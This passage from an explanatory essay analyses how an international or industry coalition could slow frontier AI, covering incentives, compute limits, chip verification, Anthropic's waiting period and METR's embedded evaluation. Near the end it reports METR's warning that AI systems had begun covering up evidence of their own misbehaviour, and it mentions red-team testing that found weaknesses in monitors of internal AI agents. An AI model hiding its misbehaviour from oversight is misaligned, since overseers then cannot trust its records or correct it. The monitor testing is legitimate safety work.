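Members could also reserve chips and models for one another. A state that relied on other members' chips would lose access to them if it left, and that loss might easily exceed what it gained by leaving. But chips also help developers go faster, so offering them as a reward for joining could weaken the restraint the reward was meant to encourage. Chips would also become a less valuable reward for China as its own chip industry improved. Access to finished models might be a safer reward, provided that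 members could stop one another from distilling them.

### Penalties on outsiders

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would put a tariff on imports from countries outside it. The Montreal Protocol used a narrower trade restriction, banning members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) reports that when Russia said it might not comply, members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and this worked.

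A penalty usually also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may not believe the threat. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat to cut off trade was believable because members feared that factories would move to countries outside the treaty. Cutting off trade protected their own industries as well as the ozone layer.

An AI coalition could face a similar problem, known as leakage, if customers, investors and researchers moved to developers that had not slowed down. Members could respond by refusing to buy outsiders' models or rent chips to them. These restrictions would help the members' own companies, which makes the threat to impose them believable but also gives those companies a reason to ask for them when safety doesn't require them.

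Wider penalties would be harder to apply. Barrett points out that governments can't realistically work out the emissions behind every traded product, and they would have the same difficulty identifying which products an outsider had made with AI. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The Montreal Protocol dealt with part of this objection by paying poorer countries' compliance costs. Penalties on a country with no frontier developer would seem particularly unfair and would gain the coalition little.

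### Five factors for companies

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. These factors correspond to the parts of the assurance game, in which slowing was the better choice if a company thought its rival was more than 33% likely to slow too. The table shows how that threshold changes when one payoff changes by 0.5 in favor of slowing.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the game | Trust needed |
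|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Each company expects the other to cooperate | None | 33% |
| Shared Upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | Mutual slowing is worth 5.5, not 5 | 29% |
| Low Exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates alone | Slowing alone is worth 0.5, not 0 | 20% |
| Low Advantage | A company gains little by exploiting a rival's restraint | Racing alone is worth 2.5, not 3 | 29% |
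| Shared Downside | Both lose a lot if neither cooperates | A mutual race is worth 0.5, not 1 | 20% |

With these numbers, protecting a company that slows alone helps more than increasing the rewards of joint success. Slowing in small steps is one way to protect such a company. Askell and colleagues also observe that being first is often worth less than companies expect, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and from its mistakes in the market. A company that believed this would have less reason to race.

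Trust between AI companies was poor for much of 2026. Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach to policy "fear-based marketing", although he later supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight and giving companies incentives to meet higher standards. Oversight may help most with trust, because a company that can see what a rival is doing doesn't have to rely as much on the rival's word.

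### Three ways to begin

A coalition could begin with the leading American companies. There are few of them, so they could probably start sooner than governments could negotiate a treaty, if antitrust law allowed it. The post on the wrong question favours this route if no deal with China is possible. It suggests that distillation deserves particular attention, because it may account for much of China's progress and seems easier to prevent than some other sources of that progress.

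Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, assumes that a slowdown would improve safety and argues that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down. By Parrack's estimate, the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Parrack concludes that the country could give up some of its lead for safety work and still match China's pace later. Parrack adds that unsafe development also causes delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

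This argument depends on the US keeping its advantage in chips and preventing China from stealing models. American computing power is also divided among rivals. If five companies shared it equally, each would have only 1.8 times China's total, and the Chinese government could try to pool China's computing power. A coalition of companies can therefore gain time, but it can't continue indefinitely without China.

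A coalition could instead start with democracies. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Such a coalition would control most of the world's chips and the machines that make them, so it could offer valuable rewards and impose serious penalties. But it would include few frontier developers outside the United States, and its members would be uniting as much to win a race as to slow it. If they wanted China to join later, they would have to decide whether to offer it the chips they had been withholding.

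The third route starts with the United States and China. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments use their September talks to define urgent safety concerns and find ways to share AI research. This route has an advantage in Barrett's model, because two parties that would both gain from joint restraint can always sustain it, since neither has any reason to hold back alone if the other leaves. Three parties may be unable to sustain it.

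Chinese analysts have doubts about a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) accepts that one company pausing alone would achieve little and that the arrangement Anthropic described would need both countries. But it argues that developers could train models secretly in private data centres, and that AI could pass through several generations before negotiators finished. It also points out that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing three days before its June call for a pause and released its strongest models five days after it.

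The Fudan analysis also objects that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups that work on AI. This objection is weaker against a short slowdown, since almost none of them could train a frontier model, but it becomes stronger as training costs fall. The suspicion about Anthropic's motives matters even if it is unfair, because China is less likely to slow down if it thinks the proposal is meant to protect an American company.

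An agreement between the United States and China is the only one of the three that could support a long slowdown, but it is probably the slowest to arrange. A slowdown by American companies could give the two governments time to negotiate. It would also be better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because the companies would be giving something up. But China might use the time to catch up, so the companies would need to say in advance when they would speed up again.

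### What middle powers can offer or withhold

Most other countries can't reach the frontier alone. According to Epoch AI's figures, all of them together acquired less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power after 2022. Their restraint would therefore do little to reduce the danger directly, but some control things that frontier developers need.

According to Yam News, nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. If either government restricted supplies, it could slow American and Chinese developers alike. But it would also damage one of its own most important industries, and Taiwan depends on American military support, so neither is likely to try this against Washington's wishes. They could more easily support a limit that the United States and China had already accepted.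 A coalition that tried to withhold chips from outsiders would fail if either Taiwan or the Netherlands refused to take part.

A country with cheap electricity has a different kind of influence, because a company might move its training there to escape a coalition's limits. The coalition would want that country to promise not to host such training, and the country could ask for something in return, such as access to members' models. Middle powers could also provide inspectors and testing institutes that neither the United States nor China controls. A country that sold chips to one side or hosted its data centres would be less convincing as a neutral party, which limits how well the most powerful suppliers could fill this role.

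## What a coalition would have to limit, check and enforce

Before a middle power can supply inspectors, the coalition has to decide what they should look for. It could limit the computing power used to train a model, the abilities the model may have, or the way a company uses it after training. Inspectors can count computing power before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A model's abilities are a better guide, but developers can't be sure of them until they have built the model.

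### Four designs

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, limited to what they could verify. Amodei thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

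In November Amodei added an outline for an American law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises it, those companies would have to:

- assess a model's risks whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- let the government or licensed testers examine their models, with the power to block both training and release;
- admit embedded evaluators;
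- wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one;
- hold back any model that passes a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one for a coalition led by the United States and China. No one could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so even a new R1 would be over the limit. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or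 makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using existing models.

The third design is Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* interprets it as a case for a treaty on computing power instead of voluntary promises by companies.

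A fourth approach would put the largest computers under an international body, much as the Baruch Plan would have done with dangerous nuclear work. Developers would apply to the body for computing time, and it could refuse a dangerous project before it began. But governments would have to hand over some of their most valuable data centres, and the officials in charge would have great power.

| Design | What it limits | Who is in charge | When the limits end |
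|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Early use of a much stronger model to build the next, and abilities that outrun safety | An American agency, with other governments joining later | After 60 to 90 days for each model, unless the agency extends the wait |
| The institute's draft | Large training projects and research towards superintelligence | A council that begins with the United States and China | When developers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades later |
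| Plan A | Computing power and progress towards superintelligence | The American and Chinese governments | 2040 in the scenario |
| An international computing body | Access to the largest computers | The body's member governments | When members agree to change it |

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before anyone has solved the safety problem. A limit that lasts until AI is proven safe avoids that risk, but members would have to agree on what counts as proof, and a country that expected to win a renewed race would have a reason to accept weaker proof.

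Some designs would also catch violations sooner than others. Under Amodei's plan, an evaluator inside a company might notice within days that staff had begun using a model too soon, and the agency could then block the model's release. Scher and colleagues' plan would station inspectors at every large cluster of chips, but a hidden cluster might go unnoticed for months. An international body could immediately cut off a project on the body's own computers, but it couldn't cut off a cluster it didn't know about.

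### What a waiting period buys

Anthropic has begun a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh adds that the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% that morning, so there was no obvious sign that the delay hurt their price.

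A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the older model. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by

*W* × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 30 to 45 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that a 14-day wait is far too short. If six more generations of models lead to one that nobody can stop, six waits would gain 84 days. Häggström assumes that no work gets done during the waits. If work continues and each new model doubles the speed of research, the six waits would gain only 42 days. Under the same conditions, six 90-day waits would gain 270 days. Häggström thinks that a company on course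 to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

A short wait would slow progress more if AI did most of the research. Suppose a new model works ten times as fast as the old one and could build its successor in a week. With a 14-day wait, during which the old model continued the work, the successor would take almost 20 days. The wait would therefore slow the kind of runaway progress that Amodei wants to prevent more than it would slow research at today's pace.

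### From a training limit to chips and days

To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, inspectors have to know how many chips could reach it and how soon. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a precision often used for training. Large projects might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. One chip would therefore need 2.5 billion seconds to reach the limit, which is about 29,000 days. The more chips work together, the sooner they get there:

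| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² (monitoring begins) | Time to reach 10²⁴ (the ban) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. As the table shows, a project with that many would need five years to break the ban, so the cap is low enough to support it. But the same project could pass the lower threshold in less than three weeks, so the cap does little to stop medium-sized projects that avoid monitoring.

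A data centre with 100,000 chips could break the ban in an afternoon. Monthly visits would come too late, so inspectors or their instruments would have to be there all the time. A low limit might still leave time to respond before the offender had a much stronger model, because a training project of 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the limit, would occupy the same chips for 289 days.

The agreement would also have to say how to count computation. Chips work about twice as fast at a lower precision, which would halve every time in the table. A developer could also train several models separately, combine them, and argue that each was within the limit.

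### How inspectors could check

Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. No single method would be enough, so they would combine records, inspections, spying and reports from insiders.

| Method | What it can find | What a rival may learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips that are missing from known sites | Where a country keeps its computing power | Sales records exist, but tracing chips already sold is harder |
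| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips and banned uses | The site's security, and perhaps how to sabotage it | Visits could begin soon, but tamper-resistant monitoring needs more development |
| Checking a training project | Work that differs from what the developer declared | Code, data and the model itself, unless the check is sealed | Experimental for the largest projects |
| Interviewing staff | Secret projects and misleading records | Research ideas and plans | Evaluators did it at Anthropic in 2026 |
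| Protecting whistle-blowers | Whatever managers hide from inspectors | Any secrets the person reveals | Partial at home, weak across borders |

Inspectors would start counting chips at the manufacturers, since only a few companies make advanced chips. They could give each new chip an identifier, follow it to a data centre and compare the number delivered with the number installed. To find older chips, Scher and colleagues suggest compulsory reporting, police and intelligence work, and looking for unexplained electricity use.

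A chip could also help prove where it is. A trusted computer sends it a message, and the chip returns a digital signature that its owner can't copy. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports an American bill called Chip Security, which concerns such location checks for exported chips. A location check shows that a chip hasn't moved to another continent, but not what it is computing.

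At a data centre, inspectors would first check whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Traditional training requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering customers can run on a small group of chips, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups. But training is becoming harder to distinguish from use, because much of modern training consists of a model attempting tasks and learning from the results, and the attempts look like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues want mechanisms built into the chips to tell the two apart, but expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until these exist.

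Inspectors could check a training project by repeating small parts of it. Suppose a developer saves the model at 1,000 points during training and records an unalterable digital fingerprint of each version. Inspectors later choose 50 of the stretches between those points at random, repeat the training and compare the results. This takes only 5% of the original computing power, and if the developer has falsified 5% of the stretches, the inspectors have about a 93% chance of choosing at least one of them. They would repeat the training on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match.

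Repeating a declared project can't reveal an undeclared one. If a developer has 10,000 chips and accounts for the work of only 9,000, it could use the other 1,000 to break the ban in 29 days. Inspectors therefore need to account for nearly all of each chip's time, including the time it was supposedly idle or under repair.

Interviews can show whether the records make sense. An evaluator might ask several engineers separately why a cluster was busy at night and compare their answers. But managers can coach staff, and a truthful engineer may not know what another team is doing.

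Whistle-blowers become more useful as a secret project grows. If each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that someone will is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. Members could raise these odds by protecting informants from dismissal and prosecution and offering them asylum. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret laboratory, or an American who told Chinese inspectors about one, would need much stronger protection.

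### What evaluators have done at Anthropic

METR began studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in August 2026, a month before Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

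METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and different analyses of the test scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

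The visitors learned things that the public could not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic's public report in August described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

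In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a problem for any law based on capability thresholds, because a company and an evaluator with access to the same data may disagree about whether a model has passed one. A limit on computing power leaves less room for such disagreements, though computing power is a poorer measure of danger.

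Anthropic could also remove any information that wasn't already public from what METR published, though METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether this affected the conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A British parliamentary committee asked about the missing passages. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply them and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

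The redactions protect Anthropic's secrets but make the study much less useful for an agreement between rivals, because OpenAI or the Chinese government would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the reasons for it. A coalition could partly solve this by letting each member nominate some of the evaluators, but members would then be sending their own people into rivals' laboratories, which would pose the same security risks as past arms inspections.

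In October Anthropic widened METR's role by starting to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

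Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from the inside, but those officials have legal authority. Amodei's November proposal would provide some of that authority by giving official testers the power to stop a project, but it would not by itself make evaluators more independent of the people they evaluate.

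Evaluators can still find faults that a company has missed. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with someone from Redwood Research, also found several. Attackers have targeted METR itself, stealing a key to public models and later probing its computers. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds the secrets of several frontier companies will attract better-equipped attackers.

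### Better methods and smaller computers

A fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as methods improve. Suppose again that, with new methods, reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much computing power each year as the year before. Developers could then train a model as good as R1 within the 10²⁴ limit about 15 months after R1. Over the ten years of delay in Plan A, the same number of calculations would become about 59,000 times as effective.

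A coalition could cut the limit by two-thirds each year to keep up. After a little over four years, however, the limit would have fallen from 10²⁴ to 10²², which 16 chips can reach in 18 days. The members would then have to track very small groups of chips, including many with ordinary scientific uses.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. They accept that models trained at the limit will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. Research is harder to check than computing power, because a new method may begin as a few pages of mathematics. But developers usually need experiments to learn whether a method works in large models, and the limit would prevent the largest experiments. A ban on research could therefore slow progress even if it didn't stop every researcher. The ban would need careful wording, because a technique that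 makes ordinary software run more efficiently may do the same for AI training.

### Hidden and scattered chips

If the world has 10 million H100s or equivalent chips and inspectors account for 99% of them, 100,000 are missing. A developer who had all of those could break the ban in seven hours. A developer with only 80 could break it within a year, and no count will be exact enough to rule out 80 missing chips.

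But a large secret cluster would have other signs. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Someone would have to supply the power, build the site and keep hundreds of workers quiet. Eighty chips are easy to hide, but in a year they would provide only a quarter of the computing power used to train R1.

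Scattering the chips would make them harder to detect. A developer could divide 100,000 chips among 6,250 places with 16 each, and each place would use about as much electricity as 20 American homes. Training one model this way would be much slower than training it on chips housed together, because the chips would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections. Methods that reduce the amount of data exchanged would make this easier, so Scher and colleagues reasonably treat them as a threat to verification. But buying and maintaining thousands of small groups of chips would leave many records and involve many people who could inform on the developer.

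A stricter treaty can increase the reward for breaking it, because a hidden cluster gives a larger advantage when everyone else is more restricted. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips brings little advantage if lawful developers have millions, but it might be the most powerful anywhere if most of the world's chips had been destroyed under the treaty.

### Research by AI inside a company

The institute's draft lets people keep using existing models, but those models can now do AI research. A data centre could obey every limit on training while the models running there looked for better training methods. This research would look like ordinary use to an inspector who measures only chips and network traffic.

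Scher and colleagues intended their halt to take effect before AI could automate AI research. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that this automation has already begun, although people still direct the work. In their November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could make it less effective. A coalition that adopted the draft now would probably need to limit what existing models may do, as well as the training of new ones.

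Amodei's waiting period addresses this problem directly, but it is hard to check. Anthropic's staff can use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and safety work can also make models more capable. An evaluator would have to read a large sample of the model's tasks and decide what each was for. Six people inside a willing company might manage that, perhaps with help from AI. It would be much harder in a foreign laboratory whose staff wanted to mislead them.

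Automation also leaves fewer witnesses. In the earlier example, the chance of a report within a year falls from 87% to 18% if AI agents let 20 people do work that once took 200. Records of the agents' actions may also become less reliable. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as their most important security systems. Evaluators would need copies of those records that neither the company nor its agents could change.

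### Punishing a major power

A coalition that included the United States and China could put great pressure on almost anyone else. Scher and colleagues propose attracting other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure, and using economic sanctions where that fails. They think the United States and China both have to lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

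Nobody has similar power over the two leaders. They would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, so a vote could hardly force either to comply. Neither would rely on a shared inspectorate alone, so each would also watch the other through its own intelligence services. If one cheated, the other's most believable response would be to stop complying too.

The threat to resume training works best if the honest country can restart quickly. If both countries keep their chips in monitored data centres, the victim of cheating can resume training within days, and a cheat gains little as long as the other side finds out in time. But either country could also break the agreement quickly. Destroying the chips would slow both cheating and retaliation, but it would make the agreement safer only if neither side could hide a substantial number of them.

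Anthropic has proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modeled on the agreements on medium-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. Those agreements are a useful precedent for inspections but a discouraging one for punishing violations, because the American withdrawal in 2019 also released Russia from the limits. Amodei's plan would keep American export controls in place during talks with China. This would preserve American leverage, but China would have to accept limits without getting the chips it wants.

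A coalition also needs a rule for false alarms. Suppose it monitors 500 data centres, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm every month. The coalition would then get about 60 false alarms a year. If there were also one real violation a year, fewer than one alarm in 50 would be genuine. A treaty that imposed sanctions after every alarm would soon collapse, so the first response would have to be a quick second inspection, which Scher and colleagues call a challenge inspection. If a country refused one, the others would have a better reason to act than the alarm alone.

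Scher and colleagues would introduce their agreement in stages, which would let governments practise inspections before much depended on them. The first stage might require only a count of new chips and advance notice of large training projects. A government that broke these rules would lose some trust but gain no decisive lead, and the others would learn how it responds when inspectors ask to visit a site it wants to keep closed.
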